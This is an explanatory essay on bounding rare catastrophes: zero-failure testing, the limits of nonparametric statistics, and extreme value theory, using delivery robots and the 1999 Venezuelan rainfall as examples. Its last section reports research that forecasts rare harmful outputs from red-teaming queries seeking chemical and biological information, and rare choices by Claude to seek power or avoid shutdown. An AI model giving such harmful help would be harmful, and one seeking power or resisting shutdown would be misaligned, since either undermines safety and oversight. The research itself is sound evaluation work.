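# Do formal models and structural priors escape unknown unknowns or relocate them?

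## What are unknown unknowns, and what would it take to escape them?

In safety engineering, an unknown unknown is a way of failing that nobody has listed, so no test, model or specification (a formal statement of what a system must or must not do) represents it. Donald Rumsfeld, then US Secretary of Defense, made the phrase famous in 2002, but engineers had worried about the problem for much longer, because unlisted failures make it hard to quantify how safe a machine is before people depend on it. Engineers usually estimate safety by running the machine many times and counting the failures. This would take too long for rare catastrophes, so they turn to proofs, simulators and other methods based on a description of the machine. It is unclear whether those methods deal with unlisted failures or just move them somewhere harder to see.

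### What a robot's engineers can fail to know

A suitcase-sized robot that carries groceries along city sidewalks might tip over at a curb 200 times in 10,000 trial deliveries. The engineers would then know about this failure and its rate, about 2 percent, and more trials would make the estimate more precise. Ordinary crashes of driverless taxis are also a known failure with a measurable rate. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports 1.28 crashes per million miles over roughly 50 million miles, or about 64 crashes, which is enough for statistical analysis.

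The engineers also worry that the battery will catch fire in somebody's hallway. They have listed this failure and understand roughly how it would happen, but it never happened in the trials, so they have no observed rate for it. Any probability they assign to it is a tail estimate, meaning an estimate for an event rarer than most or all of the observed data.

Now suppose the robot stops wherever it is when it loses its network connection. Everyone agreed that stopping was the safe thing to do, and the trial log counts each stop as a success. One evening a street festival overloads the phone network, forty robots stop at once, and a dozen of them block the only lane open to ambulances. Nothing on the list of failures looks like this. The robots met their specification, and no trial had a festival in it. (The example cheats, since writing a failure down puts it on the list. Every example of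 an unknown unknown has this defect.)

More data, or better use of the data, would help with the fire but not with the festival, where there isn't yet a quantity to estimate. A team could spend its whole budget getting an excellent figure for the battery and know nothing more about ambulances.

### What a clean record is worth

Suppose the robot has some fixed chance p of a catastrophe on each delivery, and that deliveries are independent of one another. The chance of n deliveries in a row without a catastrophe is then (1 − p)ⁿ. How large could p be before a clean record became surprising, say with a chance of only 5 percent? Set (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and take logarithms:

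n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is nearly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 10,000 clean deliveries, the engineers can say with 95 percent confidence that the chance of a catastrophe is below 3 in 10,000 per delivery. A company that makes a million deliveries a year could still have 300 hallway fires a year within that limit.

Here, "95 percent confidence" means that if the true rate were worse than the bound, a record this clean would turn up at most 5 percent of the time (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020, *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*). It does not mean there is a 95 percent probability that the robot is safe enough. Calculating that probability requires some belief about the robot from before the trials.

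The derivation doesn't refer to how the robot fails. If "catastrophe" means any death or serious injury, the bound covers battery fires, blocked ambulances and anything else that could have happened during those trials, whether or not anyone thought of it. I think this is a great advantage of testing, but a low bound takes many trials, because the bound shrinks only as fast as the record grows.

For aircraft, the failure-free testing time required is absurdly long. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, consider the best-known target from US aviation guidance, which is fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. The target is less extreme than it sounds, since by their estimate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10 percent chance of one such failure, and each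 aircraft has many critical systems. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years for one machine running continuously and 340 years for a thousand machines.

Even that figure depends on two assumptions. The first is that the hours are independent, so each one adds new evidence. A thousand robots running the same software in the same town on the same day don't supply a thousand independent hours. If the fault occurs only on ice, they will all pass or all fail depending on the weather. The second assumption is that the machine and its surroundings stay the same during the count. Zhao, Salako and colleagues state both assumptions for driverless cars and note that a major software update or a move to another country can change the failure rate. The festival was also a change in conditions, so counting would have caught the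 blocked ambulances only if the trials had included evenings like that one.

### The 1993 arguments

Two papers from 1993 turned this arithmetic into a general argument against using tests to prove extreme safety. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center started from a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight, ten times stricter than one in a billion per hour. They calculated that a tester should expect to wait 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, for a single failure with one unit on test, and 114 years with 10,000 units.

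Testing still takes too long even if programmers fix bugs along the way. Butler and Finelli took data from an experimental program whose failure rate fell steeply as programmers removed bugs, and extended the trend down to the target failure rate. On that trend, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion by asking what an observer should believe. Someone who starts with no opinion about a system and watches it run for t hours without failing should give even odds that it will run for another t hours without failing. To give even odds on a billion hours, the observer must either have already seen a billion hours without failure or have started with a strong belief in the system's reliability. In one of their examples, the required median time to failure is a million hours and the test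 lasts a thousand, so the observer must more or less believe in the million hours from the start.

Engineers routinely reach tiny failure probabilities by combining parts, but the calculation depends on whether the parts fail independently. Butler and Finelli work through an example in which separate teams write three versions of a program and the versions vote, so the system fails only when at least two are wrong at once. If each version errs once in a million executions, a rate that a laboratory can measure, and the errors are independent, two versions err together about 3 times in a trillion executions. At one execution per second, that is roughly one failure in 100 million hours. Without independence, the same measurements are consistent with anything from zero to about a 1 percent chance of failure per hour.

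A laboratory cannot test for independence at this level of reliability. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two fail together once in 10 million hours, which is about a thousand times more often than independence predicts. A laboratory could test for a hundred years, most likely see no joint failure, and wrongly conclude that the versions were independent. At failure rates high enough to measure, the evidence is against independence. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than independence predicts. Littlewood and Strigini give one reason, which is that some inputs are hard for everybody. Assuming independence therefore replaces the doubt about the system with a doubt about the assumption, which is just as hard to test.

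Regulators mostly responded by asking for something else, such as good development practice. Littlewood and Strigini quote aviation guidance that took this approach and set no numerical error rates for software, on the grounds that no available method gave trustworthy figures. Under British nuclear guidance, assessors would not credit safety-critical software with a failure probability lower than 1 in 10,000 per demand, so any further reduction in risk had to come from separate safety mechanisms.

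### 275 million miles

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, applied the zero-failure formula to American traffic deaths, then 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95 percent confidence that its death rate is no higher, a driverless fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years. To show reliably that driverless cars are 20 percent better than people, the same hundred cars would need about 11 billion miles, or 500 years. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) found that evidence from before the road tests can change the 275 million to 69 million or 476 million, depending on how strong it is. Google's test cars had driven 1.3 million miles between 2009 and 2015. Kalra and Paddock concluded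 that developers could not prove safety by driving before they put the cars on sale.

Ten years later, at the end of June 2026, Waymo, the taxi company that grew out of Google's project, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. At the rate it reported earlier in the year, more than 4 million miles a week, it would have passed 275 million in July.

That doesn't mean Waymo has met the RAND standard, which requires 275 million miles without a death. Waymo's headline figures combine deaths and serious injuries in one category, which includes about three crashes. A single death would raise the requirement to roughly 435 million miles. The miles also come from a few warm metropolitan areas with no appreciable snow, and because Waymo approves its software release by release, the record covers a series of somewhat different versions. Kalra and Paddock were also right that the evidence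 would arrive after the service had opened.

The record on serious crashes in those cities is very good, at 0.01 per million miles against 0.21 for human drivers, but it is still far from aviation's target of one in a billion per hour. At 25 miles per hour, 275 million miles takes 11 million hours. By the rule of three, a clean record of that length would give an upper bound of about 3 in 10 million per hour, which is some 270 times the target.

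### Reasoning in place of counting

Engineers who can't wait have four main alternatives. One is proof, in which they describe the robot's software mathematically and derive, say, that it never commands a speed above walking pace, whatever the sensors report. This covers sequences of sensor readings that nobody imagined, which no amount of testing can do. But Littlewood and Strigini stress that a proof applies to a formal description of the product and its environment. If somebody fits larger wheels than the description specifies, the robot will go too fast even though the theorem is still true.

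Worst-case analysis starts from a range of conditions: slopes up to 10 degrees, gusts up to 50 kilometers per hour, and loads up to 20 kilograms. Engineers call this range the uncertainty set and try to show that the robot stays upright under every condition in it, but the set doesn't include a child climbing onto the lid.

Using a computer model of the street, engineers can simulate a million deliveries overnight, including ones too dangerous to stage. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl et al., 2026) reviews 235 studies of how such models differ from real roads. A simulated driving test depends on approximate models of the road, the traffic, the sensors and the vehicle, and it creates false confidence if simulated driving is easier than real driving. The simulation can include the festival only if somebody has modeled both crowds and phone networks.

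Tail extrapolation starts with a quantity that can be measured every day, such as how close the robot passes to people's feet. Engineers fit a curve to the closest passes and extend it to the point of contact. This gives a fair estimate of the collision rate if the curve keeps its shape where there are no data and if collisions happen the same way as near misses.

In each case the engineer makes up for missing data with a structural prior, an assumption about how a system or its world is built, made before seeing the data. Proof and worst-case analysis then give a conditional guarantee that the system is safe if a stated model and its assumptions hold. Simulation and extrapolation give a conditional estimate, which is right if the model is. Better tools won't remove these conditions, since no method can bound rare catastrophes without some assumption.

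A short inequality gives the size of the problem. Write A for "the assumptions hold". Then

P(failure) ≤ P(failure given A) + P(not A)

Littlewood and Strigini recommend being at least this pessimistic, which means counting every broken assumption as a failure. A flawless proof reduces the first term to zero but leaves the second, the probability that an assumption fails, unchanged. To meet a target of one in a billion under this accounting, the assumptions must fail less often than that, which testing cannot establish either. The second term matters in practice. In a 2025 talk, *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, Strigini described the expensive analyses behind claims of very improbable accidents as "so often wrong".

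### Escape, relocation, and relocation with a gain

A method escapes unknown unknowns if its bound covers failures that nobody has listed. That includes failures caused by events outside the model, such as the festival, as well as by unforeseen inputs within it. Counting failures in trials comes closest, but only for failures that could have occurred during the trials, at rates high enough for a feasible number of trials to measure.

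A method relocates the problem if the same doubt reappears in its assumptions. Suppose the company proves that its robot never hits a pedestrian, using a model in which pedestrians move at up to 3 meters per second and never crawl out from under parked vans. The original doubt about what people might do around the robot has become a doubt about whether the model includes everything they might do.

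A method that relocates the problem still helps if the remaining doubt is smaller or easier to check. Suppose the company gives the robot a motor and gears that cannot drive it faster than 6 kilometers per hour on level ground. Its top speed then depends on a gear ratio, a battery voltage and the steepness of the local hills, instead of a hundred thousand lines of code. Somebody could still be wrong about the hills, but an inspector can measure them in an afternoon.

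An unknown can be easier to check without being smaller. For example, anyone can find out in a minute whether the phone network is up, but it may well be down on the evening of a festival.

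## Can rare catastrophes be bounded without assumptions about structure?

Rare catastrophes cannot be bounded without assumptions about structure, as a hypothetical example with two delivery robots shows. One robot never causes a catastrophe. The other behaves identically, except that each delivery has a one in ten million chance of causing one. A company buys one of the robots without knowing which, and runs a million trial deliveries.

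If it has the flawed robot, the chance of a spotless record is

(1 − 10⁻⁷)^1,000,000 ≈ e^(−0.1) ≈ 0.905

So about 90 percent of the time, the flawed robot produces the same clean record as the harmless one. If the company approves robots with clean records, it will approve a flawed one about 90 percent of the time, and if it rejects them, it will reject every harmless one. Randomizing can't bring the chance of rejecting a harmless robot plus the chance of approving a flawed one below 0.905, because if the company rejects clean records with probability q, the sum is at least q + 0.905(1 − q). If the company ignored the trials and flipped a coin, the sum would be 1.

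If the company extended its testing to 30 million trials, the flawed robot would have a 95 percent chance of failing at least once. But a robot that fails once in 3 billion deliveries would have a 99 percent chance of getting through those trials without a failure. *The Role of Assumptions in Statistical Decisions* (Hoeffding, 1956) describes a general pattern in which the worst-case risk of even the best decision rule tends to rise as a statistician relaxes the assumptions, and eventually no rule may do better than one that ignores the observations.

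The company can still use the rule of three to bound the probability of a catastrophe below 3 in a million, which is true of both robots. But a clean record doesn't bound the expected loss per delivery, which is the probability of a catastrophe times its size. If the flawed robot's catastrophe costs $10 million, the expected loss is $1 per delivery, and if it costs $10 trillion, the expected loss is $1 million. A clean record contains no catastrophes, so it gives no information about how large they are.

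Suppose a method turns trial records into upper bounds on expected loss with 95 percent confidence, and for a clean record its bound is $50 per delivery. If the flawed robot's catastrophe costs a billion dollars, the true expected loss is $100 per delivery. The record will be clean 90.5 percent of the time, and each time the $50 bound will be wrong, so the method is right at most 9.5 percent of the time. Any other finite bound would fail in the same way if the loss were large enough. An appendix to *Distribution-Free Conditional Median Inference* (2021) uses this construction, with a quantity that is nearly always zero and very occasionally enormous, to show that a sample of zeros is compatible with any mean.

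### The Bahadur–Savage theorem

*The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems* (Bahadur and Savage, 1956) proved the general result. It applies to any collection of probability distributions in which every distribution has a finite mean, every number is the mean of some distribution, and every mixture of two members is also a member. Suppose a procedure's confidence set contains the true mean with probability at least 1 − α, whichever member produced the data. Then the set must also contain each other number with probability at least 1 − α. A 95 percent interval for the mean loss would have to include a trillion dollars at least 95 percent of the time, even if every loss was zero.

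Tests do no better without assumptions about structure. If a test of the mean raises a false alarm at most 5 percent of the time, it has at most a 5 percent chance of detecting a different mean, however large the difference, so it is no better than rejecting at random 5 percent of the time. Chen (2023) explains in *Notes on The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems* that the theorem also covers testers who decide after each trial whether to run another.

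Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, give a short proof, which is the two robots in general form:

1. Take any distribution P of losses and any number y above its mean. Mix in a tiny probability ε of one enormous loss, just large enough to raise the mean to y, and call the result P′.
2. In n trials, the enormous loss turns up with probability at most nε. The rest of the time, P and P′ produce the same data.
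3. A valid procedure must include y at least 1 − α of the time under P′, so it must include y at least 1 − α − nε of the time under P. If losses have no upper limit, ε can be as small as anyone likes, and the last term disappears.

If P is "always zero", ε is one in ten million and n is a million, then P is the harmless robot and P′ is the flawed one.

Losses are never negative, so they don't meet the condition that every number is the mean of some allowed distribution. Zhu and Duchi (2026), in *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests*, construct valid tests for quantities known only to be nonnegative, and these tests give lower confidence bounds on the mean. The company could therefore establish that its robot's mean loss per delivery is at least some amount. It still could not establish an upper limit, because the proof above needs only large positive losses, which are still possible.

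The theorem concerns means and does not apply to some other quantities. Moving a ten-millionth of the probability hardly changes the median loss, however far that probability is moved. The theorem also does not apply to the probability of a catastrophe, because that is the mean of a quantity that can only be 0 or 1.

As trials accumulate, the average loss converges to the true mean for any distribution with a finite mean. But the number of trials needed to get close depends on the distribution, and without further assumptions no number is enough for all of them.

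### How a cap on losses brings the bound back

Now suppose the law limits the company's liability to $10 million per delivery. The expected loss is at most the probability of a catastrophe times $10 million. A million clean deliveries bound that probability at 3 in a million, so with 95 percent confidence the expected loss is below

(3 / 1,000,000) × $10,000,000 = $30 per delivery

The company still can't tell the two robots apart. The cap makes this matter less, since the flawed robot now costs at most $1 more per delivery than the harmless one.

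For records that contain some losses, there is a more general formula. If every loss lies between a and b, Hoeffding's inequality puts the true mean, with probability at least 1 − α, within

(b − a) · √(ln(2/α) / 2n)

of the observed average. For the clean record this gives about $13,600 instead of $30, because the formula has to cover every distribution between the two limits. *Empirical Bernstein and betting confidence intervals for randomized quasi-Monte Carlo* (2025) notes that it can be quite conservative, and describes intervals that also use the observed variance.

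No real loss is infinite, so there is always a cap, but it is useful only if it is small compared with the number of trials. A robot cannot kill more than the 8 billion people alive, but with that cap, a million clean deliveries show only that the expected number of deaths is below 24,000 per delivery. A small enough cap has to come from a contract, a law or the physics of the machine. The liability limit is one such cap, but it can mislead because it bounds what the company pays and not the harm to anyone else.

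### What the other assumptions buy

The rule of three already relies on independence. If one hidden factor decided the outcome of all million deliveries together, the record would amount to a single trial, and the 95 percent upper bound on p would be 95 percent.

Stationarity, meaning that the chances stay the same over time, lets the company apply the record to next year. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, works out what happens without it, for AI systems that testers can query but not inspect. A safe system and an unsafe one differ only when some trigger occurs, such as snow for a driverless car. The trigger has probability ε in testing and δ in use, and when it occurs the unsafe system's average loss changes by L, on a scale from 0 to 1. After m random test inputs, any estimate of the risk in use has an average error of at least

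(δL / 4)(1 − ε)^m

for one of the two systems. With a million tests, a trigger that occurs once in ten million tests but in 1 percent of real use, and L = 1, the error is at least 0.23 percentage points. That is more than 20,000 times the failure rate in testing, and a cap on losses doesn't prevent it, since the losses here already have one.

A tester who knows how much conditions have changed can correct for the change. Angelopoulos and colleagues derive such a correction for conformal prediction, which uses past errors to set a range for the next outcome. The correction requires someone to supply a measure of the distance between past and future conditions, or at least a limit on it.

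Assuming smoothness lets us extend results from tested conditions to untested ones. Suppose a robot stays 5 centimeters from its tipping point on slopes of 4 and 6 degrees, and this margin changes by at most 2 centimeters per degree. Then the margin is at least 3 centimeters on every slope in between. Without the limit on the rate of change, the robot could pass both tests and still fall over at 5 degrees.

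If we assume that large events follow a curve of known shape (a tail family), we can use common events to estimate how likely rare ones are. Mossel and Ohannessian (2015) proved in *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* that without structural assumptions, no estimator can reliably come within a small percentage of the true chance of exceeding the largest value so far, however long the record.

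Finally, a known outcome space, meaning a complete list of what can happen, lets the company score its trials correctly. Without one, a thousand more festivals would only have improved the robot's record, because the company counted stops as successes.

Data can expose some violations of these assumptions. Clustered failures, for instance, are evidence against independence. But data often can't establish that an assumption holds. Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that any finite set of points fits both a smooth curve with noise and a jagged curve with none. Hawkins (1997) proved in *Can the finiteness of a mean be tested?* that no procedure that eventually stops can decide with arbitrarily high reliability whether a nonnegative quantity has a finite mean.

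### Missing probabilities and missing outcomes

The engineers are missing only the probability of a battery fire, and each delivery without a fire lowers the upper bound on it. If they worry that their initial estimate was too confident, they can widen the prior, for example to cover rates from one in a thousand to one in a billion, and let the trials narrow it again.

Neither remedy works in the same way for the festival, which wasn't on the list. A prior distributes belief over the listed possibilities, and widening it only moves belief among them. An unlisted possibility gets no probability at all. *Unintended Consequences* (2026) makes this point about a decision maker choosing among causal models. She could shift a little probability onto the models she was missing if she knew which ones they were, but she doesn't know.

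Ordinary Bayesian updating fails here too. Piermont (2019), in *Unforeseen Evidence*, describes a patient who learns something he had never considered and so had never given a probability. Piermont proposes that the patient first extend his probabilities to the new possibilities and then update as usual. This is sensible, but it only works after the surprise, so it can't bound the risk beforehand.

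More trial deliveries help only if one of them takes place during a festival and somebody notices the ambulance. If festivals happen only in another city, more deliveries in the original city don't help.

The engineers could add "something else" to the list. Philosophers call this a catch-all, and de Canson (2024) reports in *The Nature of Awareness Growth* that many of them think no principled probability can be given to it. Richard Bradley asks on what basis anyone could choose one when we know nothing about the possibilities it contains. De Canson replies that this is no reason to exclude catch-alls, and that discovering a new possibility amounts to dividing an old one more finely. On her view, "something else" was a legitimate entry all along and the festival was a part of it that the engineers could not yet distinguish, but they would still need to assign the entry a probability.

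Schipper (2024), in *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility*, analyzes rules that supply one. Someone who can't name an outcome can still bet on "something new". If the order in which outcomes appear carries no information, along with some further conditions, the probability that the next one is new is

(αk + θ) / (T + θ)

where T is the number of observations so far, k is the number of different kinds among them, and α and θ express the person's own beliefs about novelty. Suppose 10,000 deliveries have produced 20 kinds of outcome. With α = 0 and θ = 1, a rule that goes back to Augustus De Morgan in 1838, the chance of a new kind on the next delivery is about 0.01 percent. With α = 0.5 it is 0.11 percent, eleven times as high on the same evidence.

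The Good–Turing estimator avoids those two parameters. It divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of observations, so if 4 of the 20 kinds have occurred once, the estimate is 0.04 percent. The estimate is usually close in absolute terms, but that is a weak standard for rare events, since an estimate of zero is also very close to a true probability of one in ten million. Mossel and Ohannessian construct pairs of distributions that can produce identical samples, at arbitrarily large sample sizes, even though the probability of an unseen outcome is 40 percent higher in one. *On consistent estimation of the missing mass* (Ayed, Battiston and Camerlenghi, 2018) gives a simpler proof that no estimator works for every distribution. Good–Turing works if rare kinds are plentiful enough, as they are when frequencies follow a power law, but that is again an assumption about the tail.

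Even knowing the exact probability of a new kind of outcome would not bound the expected loss, because that outcome could be as minor as a dog stealing the sausages or as serious as a dozen robots blocking an ambulance. Without a cap on the harm, the construction with the two robots applies unchanged.

### Choosing between assumptions

A million deliveries without an incident are evidence of safety, but to use them to bound the risk of a catastrophe, a company's test team has to assume that the deliveries were independent, that next year's streets will resemble this year's, and that somebody would have recognized a catastrophe. A proof requires different assumptions, about how the software runs and what the sensors can report. Since both methods depend on assumptions, the company can ask which set is more likely to hold on its streets.

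Weaker assumptions are safer, and Hoeffding showed that they sometimes require little extra data. A statistician who doesn't know the mean of a normally distributed measurement needs only one more observation to estimate its variance as well as one who does. But if the company drops the assumption that losses are capped, no number of extra deliveries will make up for it.

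## How far can extreme value theory extend a record without catastrophes?

Engineers need to know what kind of curve to fit before they can extrapolate from the delivery robot's close passes to a collision. Extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a set of measurements, gives them a small family of curves to choose from, on the assumption that the tail of the data follows one of them. Hydrologists have used the same idea since the 1940s to estimate floods larger than any on record.

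### Two limit theorems

Averages of many independent measurements follow a bell curve almost regardless of what is being measured. Maxima have a similar law. Let M be the largest of m independent measurements from one distribution. M tends to rise as m grows, so statisticians subtract a number b and divide by a number a, both depending on m, to keep it in a fixed range. Belzile and Davison (2020), in *Improved inference on risk measures for univariate extremes*, give the result, which holds under mild conditions as m grows:

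P((M − b)/a ≤ y) → exp(−(1 + ξy)^(−1/ξ))

Only the shape parameter ξ (xi) carries over from the original distribution. If ξ is negative, the measurements have an upper limit. If ξ is zero, the curve is the Gumbel distribution, whose tail falls exponentially. If ξ is positive, the tail is heavy, and the chance of exceeding a large value x falls only as x^(−1/ξ).

To use this theorem, engineers divide a record into blocks, usually years, and fit the curve to the largest value in each. That throws away a lot of data, since a year with five terrible storms counts only once. A second theorem uses every measurement above a high threshold. Whenever the first limit exists, the amounts by which measurements exceed the threshold approach a generalized Pareto distribution with the same ξ, as the threshold approaches the top of the range. In practice, engineers treat the approximation as exact above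 some threshold u:

P(X > u + y) = ζ(1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

- X is a measurement, and y is a distance above the threshold u.
- ζ (zeta) is the probability that a measurement exceeds u at all.
- σ (sigma) is a scale, in the same units as X, that sets how quickly the tail thins out just above u.
- ξ is the shape, as before. At ξ = 0 the formula becomes ζe^(−y/σ). For negative ξ, the probability is zero once y reaches −σ/ξ.

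Extrapolation relies on threshold stability. If exceedances of a threshold u follow this curve, exceedances of any higher threshold follow it too, with a new σ but the same ξ. Engineers can therefore estimate the shape parameter ξ from the data they have and use it for levels beyond the record.

The theorems require measurements that come from a single distribution and are either independent or have dependence that fades quickly. The distribution's tail must also be regular enough for a limit to exist. Most continuous textbook distributions qualify, but the Poisson distribution, which describes counts, does not.

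A subtler problem is that the curve is exact only in the limit. At any real threshold the shape is still changing, so Belzile and Davison warn that extrapolations far beyond the data will inevitably be biased. Normally distributed data, for example, have no maximum and ξ = 0 in the limit, but a fit to the top 1 percent gives a ξ of about −0.1, which implies a maximum around six standard deviations above the mean. The fitted model therefore assigns zero probability to values beyond that point, which are very rare but possible.

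### Fitting the curve

Süveges and Davison (2010), in *Model misspecification in peaks over threshold analysis*, describe the standard procedure, which goes roughly like this:

1. Choose the threshold u. If it is too low, ordinary measurements distort the tail, and if it is too high, too few measurements remain. Analysts plot the estimate of ξ for many thresholds and look for a level above which it stays put.
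2. Group exceedances that come close together, such as several days of one storm, and keep only the largest in each group. This makes independence more plausible.
3. Estimate ζ as the share of measurements above u.
4. Find the ξ and σ that make the observed exceedances most probable.
5. Compare the fitted curve with the data, then calculate the probability of the event of interest, with a confidence interval.

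Suppose the robot makes 10,000 trial deliveries. For each one, engineers record X, the number of centimeters the robot intrudes into the one-meter space around the nearest pedestrian's feet. It comes within 20 centimeters of the feet in 100 deliveries, and using that distance as the threshold gives u = 80 and ζ = 0.01. Suppose also that σ is 1 centimeter. The robot touches somebody when X reaches 100, which is 20 centimeters past the threshold, so y = 20.

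| | ξ = −0.1 | ξ = 0 | ξ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of close passes at least 1 cm past the threshold | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| Probability of contact per delivery | 0 | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Contacts at a million deliveries a year | none | one in about 50,000 years | about three a year |

The three curves are nearly the same where there are data. They predict that 35, 37 and 40 out of 100 close passes will come at least a centimeter closer, a difference that chance alone could easily produce. At the point of contact, their predictions range from the company injuring several people a year to it never injuring anyone.

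Using all 100 passes more carefully still leaves ξ poorly determined. For N exceedances, the standard error of the estimated ξ is about (1 + ξ)/√N, which here is about 0.1. An estimate of 0.05 would have a 95 percent interval from about −0.15 to 0.25, which contains all three values in the table. Cutting the standard error to 0.01 would take 10,000 close passes, or a million deliveries. Even then, an error of 0.01 in ξ can change the probability of contact sixfold.

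Shorter extrapolations are much safer. Suppose the engineers estimate ξ = 0 and the true value is 0.1, one standard error higher. An event they give a probability of one in 10,000, about the rarest that 10,000 deliveries would show, is then 2.3 times as likely as they estimate. An event they put at one in 100,000, ten times beyond the record, is 5 times as likely, and contact is about 8,000 times as likely. These figures are optimistic because they leave out the uncertainty in σ and assume the engineers fitted the right kind of curve.

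### The Venezuelan rainfall of 1999

Maiquetía airport, on the coast of Venezuela, received 410 millimeters of rain on December 15, 1999. This was almost three times the previous daily record. The floods and landslides of that week killed an estimated 30,000 people.

Analysts had fitted a Gumbel distribution to the airport's annual maxima, and Süveges and Davison report that no diagnostic had indicated a bad fit. Under that model, a day with 410 millimeters of rain should occur once every 17.6 million years.

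In *Anticipating catastrophes through extreme value modelling*, Coles and Pericchi (2003) reanalysed the record from before the storm and found that such a day was much more plausible than that. In a follow-up, *A case for a reassessment of the risks of extreme hydrological hazards*, Sisson, Pericchi and Coles (2005) showed how the estimate changes with the model. The figures below come from the follow-up.

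| Model, fitted without the 1999 storm | Average wait for 410 mm in a day |
|---|---|
| Annual maxima, with ξ fixed at zero | 17.6 million years |
| Annual maxima, with ξ estimated | 4,280 years |
| The same, averaged over the uncertainty in the parameters | 660 years |
| Daily data, one model for the whole year | 260 years |
| Daily data, two seasons | 130 years |

Most of the change comes from the first step. The Gumbel model, which hydrologists had adopted partly out of tradition, assumes that ξ is zero. When the analysts estimated ξ from the data instead, the expected wait became about 4,000 times shorter.

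In the second step, which is Bayesian, the analysts averaged the predictions for all plausible values of ξ instead of using only the best estimate. Heavy tails dominate such an average. In the robot example, weighting the three curves equally gives a contact probability of about one in a million, nearly all of it from the curve with ξ = 0.2.

Splitting the year mattered because the storm came in the dry season. *On Bayesian Curve Fitting Via Auxiliary Variables* (2009) found that ξ and σ at the same airport are higher in the dry season, so its rare storms are more extreme. A single model for the whole year blends them with the milder extremes of the wet season. Modeling the two seasons separately puts the chance of a day like December 15 at some point in 50 years at about one in three.

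That is a big improvement, and a planner with the last estimate would have had good reason to prepare. But the analysts already knew about the storm when they chose their model. Süveges and Davison show how much freedom an analyst without that knowledge would have had. They fitted the dry-season data from before the storm with two thresholds that had both passed their checks fairly well. The lower one gave ξ = 0.27 and a wait of about 600 years, and the higher one gave ξ = −0.03 and about 30 million years. Each ξ had a standard error of 0.14, and neither fit looked poor. The limit theorem is a reason to prefer higher thresholds, so a conscientious analyst might well have chosen the higher one and estimated a wait of 30 million years.

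Cautious estimates can also be expensive. For San Juan in Puerto Rico, Sisson and colleagues used a similar Bayesian model of annual maxima and predicted more than 1,400 millimeters of rain in a day once in a thousand years. Hydrologists told them that rainfall that heavy might be physically unrealistic, and a city that built its drains for it could waste a lot of money. The analysts tried capping the model's rainfall at a physical maximum, but they recommend this only where the maximum is firmly known.

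### Forecasting rare answers from language models

A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so it can refuse a request a thousand times and then comply. A company that tests a model on a thousand queries and then releases it to people who send billions will miss many such failures.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) applies extreme value theory to this problem. It starts from the elicitation probability p, the chance that a given query produces the unwanted behavior on one try. Two queries can both produce refusals in a test even if p is 1 in 100 for one and 1 in a billion for the other. Measuring p therefore gives information about failures that haven't happened yet, just as the robot's distance from people's feet does.

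The forecast has three steps:

1. Convert each query's p into a score, −log(−log p), which rises with p and has no upper limit.
2. Assume that the scores have a Gumbel tail. If Q(n) is the score that only one query in n exceeds, then log(1/n) = a·Q(n) + b for large n, which is a straight line.
3. Fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test, extend the line to the number of queries expected in use, and convert the result back into a probability.

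Suppose the line puts p at one in a million for the worst query in 100 and at one in a hundred for the worst in 1,000. On this scale, each tenfold increase in queries replaces p with its cube root. The forecast for p is therefore 22 percent for the worst query in 10,000 and 60 percent for the worst in 100,000.

A Gumbel tail means ξ = 0, the same choice that failed in Venezuela, although here it applies to a transformed score. The theorem also allows the other two shapes. Jones and colleagues motivate their choice by analogy with scaling laws, which describe how language models improve regularly with more training. They could also check the forecasts, which supports the choice better than the analogy does.

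For each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, they had a model write 100,000 queries designed to extract information from versions of Claude, Anthropic's language model. They split the queries into small test sets and large "deployment" sets, and used the small sets to forecast the highest p in the large ones. Sampling thousands of answers per query would have been expensive, so in most experiments they calculated the probability of one particular harmful sentence.

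When the Gumbel method used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, its forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 86 percent of the time. Across all test sizes, 72 percent of forecasts were that close, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. Its forecasts were also more often too low, which creates false confidence, at 72 percent of the time compared with 34 percent for the Gumbel method.

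The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, even though 72 percent of forecasts landed within one order of magnitude. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28 percent must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 3,000. So the method is usually useful, but some of its forecasts are badly wrong, and a developer can't tell in advance which ones.

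The researchers also tried less hostile settings. They gave Claude 100,000 different sets of background instructions and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the bell-curve method.

#### Sampling from an unsafe copy

The probability of one particular sentence is a poor stand-in for the probability of a harmful answer, because a model can give the same instructions in many different words. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, estimate the second probability directly. (Other methods try to work out such probabilities from a network's internal structure.)

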